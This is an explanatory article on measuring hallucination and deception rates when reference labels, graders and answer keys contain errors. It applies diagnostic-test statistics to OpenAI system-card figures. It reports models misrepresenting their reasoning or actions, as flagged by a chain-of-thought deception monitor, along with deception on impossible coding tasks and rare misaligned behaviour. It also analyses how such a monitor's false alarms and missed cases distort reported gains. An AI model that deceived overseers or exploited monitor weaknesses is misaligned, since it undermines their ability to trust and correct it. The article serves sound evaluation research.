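# Measuring alignment and hallucination improvements when the reference labels contain errors

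## What a reported improvement is measured against

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which the field calls hallucination, and sometimes misrepresent what they have done, which it calls deception. Developers measure both in much the same way. They label a model's responses to a set of prompts as faulty or sound and publish the faulty share, usually beside the share for the previous model. The labels contain errors, which can shrink or inflate the published difference. The same problem arose in medicine long before it arose in AI. Doctors often have to judge a new diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with, and biostatisticians have developed methods for doing so.

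Suppose a developer announces that "the new model hallucinates half as often". The claim compares two percentages, each calculated from responses that a person or program labelled as hallucinated or not hallucinated. To interpret the claim, a reader needs to know what the labeller compared those responses with.

Announcements can leave unclear what an improvement is measured against. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the new default model for ChatGPT produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law. The figure comes from internal evaluations, and the announcement does not describe how OpenAI labelled the claims. The size of an improvement also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI reported that the new model writes more concise answers, and a model that writes less makes fewer claims of every kind, so the number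 of false claims could fall with no gain in accuracy per claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an account of its safety tests, compares gpt-5-thinking with the older o3 model in two units. The share of claims that were erroneous was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking, while the number of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower.

### Where the labels come from

A reference label is the verdict that an evaluation treats as true for a given response, whatever its source. Developers usually get these labels from a fixed answer key, a grader, a human rater or a reference answer written by a model.

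An answer key is a list of questions with their accepted answers. One example is SimpleQA, a set of fact-seeking questions with short answers, on which OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 40% for gpt-5-thinking and 46% for o3. Scoring against a key also requires a rule for deciding whether a free-form response matches the accepted answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules used in several well-known papers. Many use ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score between 0 and 1, but the threshold for a correct answer is 0.3 in one paper and 0.5 in others, so an answer that scores 0.4 counts as correct in the first and as a hallucination in the others. Other researchers use a language model to judge whether the answers match, which *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes as common practice in tests of short factual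 answers.

When no answer key exists, a developer can have a strong model write the reference answers and compare responses with those. The procedure is the same, but the reference answers now include the model's mistakes. If one contains a wrong date, the comparison flags every response with the right date and passes any that repeat the error.

A grader is a language model that labels another model's responses directly, with or without a reference answer. For the system card, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each response. Other copies of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, looked them up on the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure. o3 was also one of the models being compared. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified user conversations, had the new model write a new last turn, and "automatically labeled" the results for disallowed content.

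Human raters are a slow and expensive reference. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses them as its primary reference and gives them written rules, under which an answer that relies on phrases such as "many people believe" counts as a hallucination but a cautious answer does not. Human raters also make mistakes. Two graduate students who labelled 200 factual claims for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) agreed on only 73% of them.

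The choice of source can also change what the evaluation counts as a hallucination. Suppose the key gives "Shakespeare" as the author of *Hamlet* and a model answers "William Shakespeare, around 1600". A labeller that flags anything the key does not support will flag the date, but one that flags only contradictions and false details will not. Valjakka and colleagues call the first criterion reference faithfulness and the second factual correctness. Both use the label "hallucination".

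### One table of 1,000 responses

The basic quantities all come from a single table. A fault here is whatever an evaluation counts, such as a false claim or a deceptive statement, and a "positive" is a response with the fault. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical responses whose true status is known, all labelled by a grader.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 160 | 80 | 240 |
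| Grader passes | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate (θ) | Share of all responses that have the fault | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Flag rate (p) | Share of all responses that the grader flags | 240/1,000 = 24% |
| Sensitivity (s) | Share of faulty responses that the grader flags | 160/200 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | Share of sound responses that the grader flags | 80/800 = 10% |
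| Specificity (1 − f) | Share of sound responses that the grader passes | 720/800 = 90% |
| Precision | Share of flagged responses that are faulty | 160/240 = 67% |
| Youden's J (s − f) | How well the grader separates faulty from sound | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

A developer who publishes the grader's raw output reports a rate of 24%, although the true rate is 20%. The flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms: p = sθ + f(1 − θ), which here is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that researchers routinely treat such raw outputs as estimates of a model's quality, without correcting them or giving a confidence interval.

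J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for a useless one, and it reflects failures that sensitivity alone does not. Valjakka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade 300 answers from the small model Mistral-7B under a prompt that asked for faithfulness to the reference. Measured against a human annotator's labels for factual correctness, the grader flagged all 153 hallucinated answers, a sensitivity of 100%, but it also flagged 144 of the 147 correct ones. Its J was therefore 0.02, close to the 0 it would have scored by flagging every answer.

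Simple agreement with human raters has a similar weakness. In the table above, the grader is right on 880 responses, or 88%. A program that passed every response would be right on 800, or 80%, and its J would be zero. OpenAI validated its web-connected grader by asking people to judge the same claims, and found 75% agreement. Its staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the size of the bias depends on both s and f, and a single agreement figure isn't enough to calculate them.

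The grader's instructions can change these rates substantially. On 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, another small model, the human annotator found hallucinations in 45%. GPT-5.4 flagged 81% of the same answers with the faithfulness prompt and 47% with a factual-correctness prompt. Its sensitivity fell from 99% to 90%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 66% to 12%. Changing the prompt reduced the reported rate for the same answers by 42%, close to the "half as often" in the invented claim.

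Papers differ in which outcome they count as positive. Valjakka and colleagues count a hallucination as the positive, as the table does. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, count a *correct* response as the positive, and so does Fiedler. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' sensitivity (q₁) is therefore specificity as defined here, and their specificity (q₀) is sensitivity. Their θ is accuracy, or one minus the fault rate. For the grader in the table, they would report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. J is 0.70 under either convention, but precision changes from 67%, the share of flagged responses that are faulty, to 95%, the share of passed responses that are correct. Anyone who copies an error rate from one paper into another's formula should first check which outcome each paper codes as 1.

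### Index tests and reference standards

In medicine, the test being evaluated is called the index test, and the reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. A typical example, from Broemeling's *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011), is a study of 1,465 people in which the index test was an exercise stress test for coronary artery disease and the reference standard was an angiogram. Measured against the angiogram, the stress test had a sensitivity of about 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 26%.

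Many doctors would call the angiogram the gold standard, a phrase medical writers use in two senses. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic tests, reserves it for a reference standard that is free of error. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) likewise requires 100% sensitivity and specificity. Clinicians also use the phrase for the best practical test, which can still be wrong. The *Review of Two Decades of Cholera Diagnostics* found that newer tests performed better than the gold standard, which could not happen if the standard were always right. Some would drop the phrase altogether. In a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, cited in *Digital Shade Matching in Dentistry*, P. Finbarr Duggan complained that it "smacks of dogma". It is safer to write "reference standard"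 and then ask how often it is wrong.

Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and the patients tested. A grader's error rates may likewise depend on whose responses it grades.

### Two problems that look alike

The same imperfect grader appears in two kinds of study, and it plays a different part in each.

When a developer wants to know how often a model produces faults, the grader acts as a screening test, like a cheap test that a health agency gives to a whole population to learn how common a disease is. The agency wants the true rate θ but observes p, the rate of positive results. Lee and colleagues address this problem, treating human judgement as the truth. Existing corrections recover θ from p once s and f are known. Testing a claim that one model hallucinates less than another is the same kind of problem, with two fault rates to estimate.

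A detector predicts whether a response is hallucinated. When a researcher measures a detector's accuracy, the detector is the index test and the grader supplies the reference standard. The grader's mistakes then distort the detector's score rather than a percentage of bad responses. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call this effect reference standard bias.

The table shows how large that distortion can be. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 200 faulty responses among the 1,000. Scored against the grader's labels, it would catch only 160 of the 240 responses the grader flagged, for an apparent sensitivity of 67%. It would also flag 40 of the 760 responses the grader passed, for an apparent false-alarm rate of 5%. A worse detector that shared the grader's mistakes would score higher than this perfect one.

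How much this matters depends on how closely the labels match human judgement. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) scores detectors against labels from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Two people checked 400 of its verdicts on short answers, and each agreed with it at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 or more. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) With agreement this high, the grader's mistakes should have little effect on a detector's score. Agreement was lower for the graders that Valjakka and colleagues tested, with kappa against the human labels ranging from 0.02 to 0.78 depending on the grader, the prompt and the model that wrote the answers.

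When people check the grader itself, the roles change again: the grader becomes the index test and the human labels become the reference standard. A study that measures a fault rate properly usually includes a small check of this kind to estimate s and f.

### How medicine sorts its methods

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues searched the medical literature for ways to evaluate a test when the gold standard is missing or imperfect. They kept 209 of 6,127 articles and sorted the methods into four groups. The methods assess the accuracy of tests, so they apply directly to scoring a detector or checking a grader. They apply to measuring a fault rate only indirectly, through the grader's error rates.

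The largest group, with 51 methods, covers studies in which a gold standard exists but only some participants receive it. In mammography, as Broemeling describes, women with a positive result usually have a tissue examination, while women with a negative result usually do not. Computing accuracy from the checked cases alone produces verification bias. An AI developer risks the same bias by asking people to re-check only the responses that a grader flagged. Forty-eight of the 51 methods correct for the unchecked cases, and the other three handle studies in which those cases received a different, weaker reference test.

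A second group of seven methods corrects for an imperfect reference standard when its sensitivity and specificity are known from elsewhere. These methods use simple algebra to adjust the index test's apparent accuracy. In the example above, they would use the grader's s and f to estimate the detector's true score.

When the reference's error rates are unknown, researchers combine several imperfect tests, and the review lists four ways to do so. Discrepancy analysis applies a further test only to cases where two tests disagree. The review advises against the usual form of this method because its estimates are biased. Latent class models treat the truth as unobserved and infer each test's error rates from how the tests agree and disagree. A composite reference standard combines several tests, excluding the one being evaluated, by a rule fixed in advance. In the fourth method, a panel of experts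 decides each case.

The last group contains methods that fit in no other group, including laboratory validation, studies of agreement between tests, and the test positivity rate (the share of participants who test positive). AI developers rely heavily on the last two. A flag rate is a test positivity rate, and OpenAI's 75% figure for its grader comes from a study of agreement. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues recommend both only as exploratory tools alongside other methods, because neither is robust enough to establish how well a test diagnoses.

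## What constant labelling errors do to a reported gain

A developer who compares two models usually labels both with the same grader. The simplest assumption about the grader's mistakes is that it catches the same share s of each model's faulty responses and wrongly flags the same share f of each model's sound ones. Under this assumption, and apart from sampling noise, the mistakes can make a real gain look smaller but not larger.

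The assumption requires at least the same grader version, instructions and prompts for both models. Figures from two separate announcements rarely meet this requirement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, warns against directly comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Even a single grader can have different error rates for two models, in which case the results below may not hold.

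### From the fault rate to the flag rate

The flag rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms, and rearranging that sum brings out Youden's J:

p = θs + (1 − θ)f = f + (s − f)θ = f + Jθ

The flag rate therefore rises in a straight line, from f when no response is faulty to s when every response is.

When two models are compared, f cancels out of the difference between their flagged rates, leaving p₁ − p₂ = J(θ₁ − θ₂). The grader in the table of 1,000 responses had s = 0.80, f = 0.10 and J = 0.70. If the old model's fault rate is 20% and the new model's is 10%, this grader flags 24% and 17% of their responses, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 7. The smaller difference is also harder to tell from chance. At these rates, the developer needs about 2.6 times as many responses to detect it as they would with a perfect labeller.

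Because the flag rate can't fall below f or rise above s, published rates limit how large a grader's errors could have been. In one test for its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and measured how often each model responded deceptively. It reported rates of 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. If the labelling errors were constant, s was at least 87% and f at most 9%, so J was at least 0.78 and the true fall was between 78 and 100 percentage points.

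A single model's flag rate can be too high or too low. The bias is p − θ = f − θ(f + 1 − s), which is zero at θ = f/(f + 1 − s). The flag rate is too high below that point, where false alarms outnumber missed faults, and too low above it. For the grader in the table, that point is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Lee and colleagues derive the same threshold for accuracy. In their example, a grader that passes 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates any accuracy below 75%, which means it understates any fault rate above 25%.

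Announcements usually give a percentage reduction, and this behaves differently from the difference in points. Dividing the difference by the old model's flag rate gives:

(p₁ − p₂)/p₁ = (1 − f/p₁) × (θ₁ − θ₂)/θ₁

Sensitivity does not appear in the multiplier, so a grader that misses half of each model's faults but raises no false alarms still gives the correct percentage reduction. False alarms always shrink the reported reduction. In the example above, the fault rate halves from 20% to 10%, but the flag rate falls by only 29%.

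### The GPT-5 deception monitor

The GPT-5 system card contains almost enough information to apply this formula to a real claim. OpenAI used a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) to find responses that misrepresented that reasoning or the model's actions. On a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, a 56% reduction.

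OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. Recall is another name for sensitivity, so s = 0.84. The false-alarm rate is harder to obtain, because precision also depends on how common deception was in the internal set. If a share π of that set was deceptive, then:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)), and so f = s × (1 − precision)/precision × π/(1 − π)

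With OpenAI's figures, the false-alarm rate f is about 0.197 × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of the set that is deceptive. If half the set were deceptive, f would be about 20%, and if 5% were, it would be about 1%. The system card does not give π, so f can't be calculated.

The production figures rule out part of this range. Since the monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, f was at most 2.1% in production. If the error rates were the same on the internal set as in production, less than about 10% of the internal set was deceptive. A developer who wants to measure recall has good reason to include more deceptive examples than that. If OpenAI did, the monitor's false-alarm rate was higher on the internal set than in production, and its sensitivity may have differed too.

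The table takes s = 0.84 and works out the true rates for four possible values of f.

| False-alarm rate (f) | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking | Absolute fall | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 3.2 points | 56% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 3.2 points | 63% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.3 points | 71% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 3.3 points | 96% |

The absolute fall barely changes, because J only moves from 0.84 to 0.82, but the relative reduction ranges from about 50% to nearly 100%. At f = 0.5%, the flag rate is too low for o3 (4.8%) and too high for gpt-5-thinking (2.1%).

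Precision falls as faults become rarer, even when s and f stay the same, so the published precision of 81% is unlikely to fit both models. Multiplying both flag rates by 0.81 and dividing by 0.84 gives 4.6% and 2.0%, which leaves the reduction at 56%. If precision was 81% on o3's responses, then f was about 1%, precision on gpt-5-thinking's responses was only about 55%, and the true reduction was about 70%.

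If the labelling errors are constant, the relative reduction is at least 56%, whatever the monitor's sensitivity. The absolute fall does depend on sensitivity. If s was 0.60 in production and f was 1%, the fall was 4.6 points instead of 3.3. The 56% minimum depends heavily on the false-alarm rate being the same for both models, since a rate one point lower for gpt-5-thinking could account for more than a third of the 2.7-point difference.

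False alarms matter much less when faults are common. On coding tasks with obstacles that the models couldn't overcome, OpenAI reported deception rates of 47% for o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking, a 64% reduction. If the false-alarm rate were 2% for both models, the true reduction would be only slightly larger, at 67%.

Recent safety claims often concern rare behaviour, where the effect is strongest. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported that Astra was flagged for more severe misaligned behaviour about 53% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It described the behaviour as very rare overall. When faults are rare, f/p₁ is close to the share of the old model's flags that are false alarms. If that share was a quarter for Sol, the true reduction was about 71%. The share can't have been much above 47%, because false alarms alone would then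 have given Astra more flags than it received.

A constant false alarm rate can also make steady progress appear to slow. Suppose s = 0.84 and f = 1%, and the true fault rate halves with each new model, from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%. The flag rate falls from 7.6% to 4.3%, 2.7% and 1.8%. A developer would report reductions of 43%, 38% and 31%, although the true reduction was 50% each time.

### When the answer key is wrong

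The same formula applies to an answer key with mistakes. Suppose 5% of its entries are wrong and never match the model's answer. Every wrong answer then counts as an error, so s = 1, and 5% of right answers also count as errors, so f = 5%. The measured error rate is 5% + 0.95θ.

| | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 4% | 60% |
| Measured error rate | 14.5% | 8.8% | 39% |

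A model that answered every question correctly would still have a measured error rate of 5%. This 5% is the benchmark's noise floor, and the corresponding accuracy of 95% is its noise ceiling.

On a real multiple-choice test, a wrong key matches some wrong answers. With four options and random mistakes, it would match one in three, which lowers s only to about 98%. The distribution of wrong keys across questions matters more. If they are concentrated on hard questions, a weak model loses less to them than a strong one, because it would have answered many of those wrongly anyway. The false-alarm rate is then higher for the strong model, and the measured gain shrinks further.

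### How many keys are wrong

Recent audits suggest that 5% is optimistic for difficult benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, which are research-level or otherwise very hard mathematics. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI's June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all.

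Mathematicians had already reviewed these problems before release. According to systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 problems found two wrong reference answers and six problems with missing assumptions. Two in 35 is about 6%, but because the sample is so small, the true share of wrong answers could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 19%. The reviews also counted different things. A problem with a missing assumption needs correcting, but its published answer may still be the one everyone gives.

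Coding benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark are broken. Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn a plain-English question into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD and 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI agent examined every example, then human experts judged each case it flagged and looked for similar errors elsewhere. One question was about grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counted kindergarten.

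Preference data, in which people mark the better of two responses, is harder to audit because there is often no clear right answer. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines the test portion of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset used in alignment research. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly drawn pairs to be mislabelled. The figure depends on how strict the judging is. Across the whole audit, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three models judged 118 pairs to be errors, and all three agreed on 38.

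Some benchmarks have fewer errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used responses from 114 models to seven benchmarks to find questions on which stronger models were *less* likely to match the reference answer. A language model used as a check rated 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the others, which works out at 6 or 7% overall. Some of the errors came from older benchmarks whose questions the developers had reused. Averaging scores over several benchmarks may therefore count the same wrong answer several times.

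### What wrong keys do to rankings

If labelling errors are constant and J is above zero, a model with fewer faults always has a lower expected flag rate. The errors would then shrink the differences between models but change their order only by chance.

Correcting errors in BIRD changed the ranking of agents a great deal. Jin and colleagues drew 100 examples at random, corrected the 48 that had errors, and re-ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions. Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL dropped from second place to eleventh. The rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

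Part of this is chance, since accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of four or five points, so agents with similar scores can easily swap places. But chance is unlikely to explain a 19-point rise. The sample also seems representative, because the agents' original ranking on it correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set.

The errors did not affect all agents equally. Correcting them turned 26 of CHESS's failures into passes, but only seven of DTS-SQL's. Some reference queries counted duplicate entries where the question called for distinct ones, so an agent that wrote the correct query failed. SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators on two of these questions and lost credit for them once the reference queries were fixed. Jin and colleagues also rewrote 19 of the questions, so some of the changes in results reflect clearer wording as well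 as better labels.

These results also show why an audit's error share isn't the same as f. Nearly half the examples had errors, but on average correction changed the verdict on only about 24 of each agent's 100 answers. About 16 went from fail to pass and 8 from pass to fail, so the wrong keys had caused both false failures and false passes.

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) came much closer to the constant-error pattern. Removing 125 suspect questions raised the scores of all 12 models by two to three points and left their order almost unchanged. But the auditors had mostly re-checked questions that models missed or disagreed on, and audits of that kind can't establish how common wrong keys are in the whole benchmark. The same limit applies to the study described in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), which began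 with 5,406 questions.

### Scores near the ceiling, and above it

As models improve, their scores approach the noise ceiling and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that HealthBench, its public test of health conversations, "is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models", and recommended the newer HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. Both scores below include OpenAI's adjustment for response length.

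| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

A flat score doesn't establish a noise ceiling, because the models might have stopped improving at what the test measures. OpenAI's better evidence is that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other held-out tests much better than gains on HealthBench did. The remaining change in HealthBench scores is also small enough for a scoring choice to reverse it. Without the length adjustment, the score fell from 58.4 for GPT-5.5 to 56.9 for Astra.

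Some models score higher on a mislabelled benchmark than a perfect classifier would. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark for classifying scanned documents and finds that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. A classifier that always chose the correct category would therefore score about 89.5%, yet one published result is 98.8%. Even if every label that model failed to match was wrong, it still reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model can match many test labels by recalling labels from training.

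Land and Bikel found a similar case among reward models, which are trained to score responses by how much people would prefer them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the reference on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, and we can't tell which from the responses alone. Either way, matching wrong labels raised its score, which would not happen if the labelling errors were constant.

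## Checking whether the labels are equally accurate for both models

Labelling errors that occur at the same rates for both models can hide part of a real gain, but they can't create a false one. If a grader is more accurate on one model's responses than on the other's, its mistakes can also exaggerate a gain, create a false one or make the better model look worse. Epidemiologists call this differential error. A developer who has measured a grader's accuracy on the old model's responses therefore still has to check it on the new model's.

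### Splitting the reported difference

Call the old model A and the new model B, and give each its own sensitivity and false-alarm rate. If the grader had treated B's responses exactly as it treated A's, it would have flagged a share f_A + J_Aθ_B of them. It actually flagged θ_Bs_B + (1 − θ_B)f_B. Separating the difference between those two figures from the true change in the fault rate gives:

p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B(s_B − s_A) + (1 − θ_B)(f_B − f_A)

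| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_A(θ_B − θ_A) | The true change in the fault rate, shrunk as it would be under constant errors |
| θ_B(s_B − s_A) | The change in flags because the grader catches a different share of B's faulty responses |
| (1 − θ_B)(f_B − f_A) | The change in flags because the grader wrongly flags a different share of B's sound responses |

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives the same decomposition for successive versions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The reported change has the wrong sign when the sum of the two error terms has the opposite sign to the true change and is larger in magnitude than J_A(θ_B − θ_A).

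Suppose the grader flags 80% of the old model's faulty responses (s = 0.80) and 10% of its sound ones (f = 0.10), and the old model's fault rate is 20%. The new model's fault rate is 10%, and the grader still flags 80% of faulty responses but now flags 20% of sound ones. The flag rate rises from 24% to 26%, although the new model has half as many faults. Now suppose instead that the new model's fault rate is also 20% and f stays at 0.10, but the grader's sensitivity falls to 60%. The flag rate drops from 24% to 20%, and the developer reports an improvement even though the fault rate has not changed.

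When faults are rare, a small gap between the models in the false-alarm rate can matter more than a large gap in sensitivity. At a fault rate of 2%, a 10-point gap in sensitivity changes the flag rate by 0.2 points, while a one-point gap in the false-alarm rate changes it by almost a full point.

### The tipping point

Published results seldom include separate label error rates for each model. A reader can still do a tipping-point calculation by finding the error rates at which the reported gain would disappear and judging whether those rates are plausible.

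OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's, but OpenAI published only a single recall figure, 84%. If that recall applies to o3 and the monitor raised no false alarms, o3's true deception rate is 5.7%. The true rate for gpt-5-thinking depends on what share of its deceptive responses the monitor caught.

| Recall on gpt-5-thinking | Its true deception rate | Change from o3 |
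|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2.5% | 56% lower |
| 60% | 3.5% | 39% lower |
| 45% | 4.7% | 18% lower |
| 37% | 5.7% | None |
| 25% | 8.4% | 47% higher |

The tipping point is a recall of about 37%. If both models share a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

tipping-point s_B = f + J_A × (p_B − f)/(p_A − f)

With f at 1% for both models, recall on gpt-5-thinking would have to fall to 25% to cancel the gain.

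False alarms alone could also explain the difference. If recall was 84% for both models, the gain would vanish if the false-alarm rate was about 2.8 points higher for o3 than for gpt-5-thinking. But more than half of o3's flags would then be false, which fits poorly with the published precision of 81%. Both kinds of error could also occur together. If precision was 81% on o3's responses and the monitor raised no false alarms on gpt-5-thinking's, the tipping point for recall is 45%.

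### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

Fiedler measured such gaps directly, using two small models with similar scores, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key served as the truth. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked a grader whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to estimate the grader's error rates and the rest to compare the models. Fiedler also corrected both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, to imitate a developer who has labels only for an existing model.

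The figures below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, so a positive number favours Gemma 3.

| Subject and grader | True difference | Raw grader | Corrected with shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 |

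The 95% confidence interval for every raw and corrected figure in the table excluded zero. In biology, a developer relying on the raw figure would have been confident that the better model was worse.

The biology result came from Mistral Large wrongly flagging 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. In the decomposition, this gap added about 18.5 points to Gemma 3's flag rate relative to Qwen's. The true difference between the models subtracted 1.8 points, and a small gap in sensitivity subtracted another 1.1. The total of 15.6 points is somewhat more than the 12.7 measured with the grader's labels because Fiedler estimated the error rates on different questions.

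Both graders wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, so the cause is probably something in the answers rather than a quirk of one grader. Perhaps Gemma 3 often chose the right letter after reasoning that didn't support it. In that case the graders were right about the reasoning, but their verdicts were a poor measure of accuracy.

In mathematics the models nearly tied, but the raw comparison favoured Qwen by about four points. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models, and both graders looked acceptable on this check because the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Fiedler treats such an interval as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. One reason is that if a grader is stricter with one model, so that s and f both rise by five points, the flag rate also rises by five points but J stays the same. Mistral Large's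 false-alarm rate in mathematics was 11% for Gemma 3 and 5% for Qwen, and the confidence interval for that difference excluded zero. Comparing s and f separately is therefore safer than comparing only J.

A grader can compare two models correctly even when it grades both inaccurately. On law questions, Mistral Large's grades put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6. The grades overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled in the comparison.

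These graders had a hard task, and their J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across the four subjects tested. A grader that can see the answer key should make fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for its accuracy to differ between models. But many evaluations of deception or misbehaviour have no answer key.

### Reusing one model's error rates

The standard correction for a grader's mistakes subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate and divides by J. Measuring s and f takes human labels, so it is tempting to measure them once on the old model and reuse them. Applying A's error rates to B gives:

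(p_B − f_A)/J_A = θ_B + [θ_B(s_B − s_A) + (1 − θ_B)(f_B − f_A)]/J_A

The correction removes the shrinkage, but it also enlarges the differential error by dividing it by J_A. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves this as a theorem about transport bias, which comes from applying error rates from one set of responses to another. In that paper, success is the positive class, but the formula has the same form. Even with more labels from model A, the estimate converges to the wrong value unless the error terms happen to cancel.

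The measured ranking of two models is reversed when the difference between their biases is larger than the true difference between them and has the opposite sign. If the developer corrects both models with A's error rates, the corrected difference is (p_B − p_A)/J_A. When J_A is positive, this has the same sign as the raw difference, so a shared correction can't fix a reversed ranking. In the biology test, Mistral Large's verdicts gave Qwen a false lead of 12.7 points, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased that lead to 33 points.

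A grader can be more accurate for one model than for another even if it doesn't know which model it is reading. Ameur and colleagues assume that a grader's error rates depend only on the truth and on features of the agent's trajectory (the record of its actions and outputs), such as length, task type or number of tool calls. Agents produce different mixes of trajectories, so the grader's average error rates differ between them.

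In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, the shared correction used the grader's exact error rates on the calibration trajectories, so any remaining bias came from applying those rates to other agents. The largest bias was 0.245, or 24.5 percentage points of success rate. The correction's 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Human checks on a random sample of each agent's own trajectories kept the largest bias below 0.003. The simulation shows that the shared correction can fail badly, but the size of the failure depends on the conditions chosen.

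Running the grader several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because extra votes make the grader wrong more consistently on the kinds of trajectory where it is usually wrong. Another option is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of trajectory, but this takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues sorted trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use, and required at least five successes and five failures in each. With 600 labelled trajectories, only 21% of the trajectories they wanted to correct belonged to a kind with enough labels, compared with 80% when they had 4,800.

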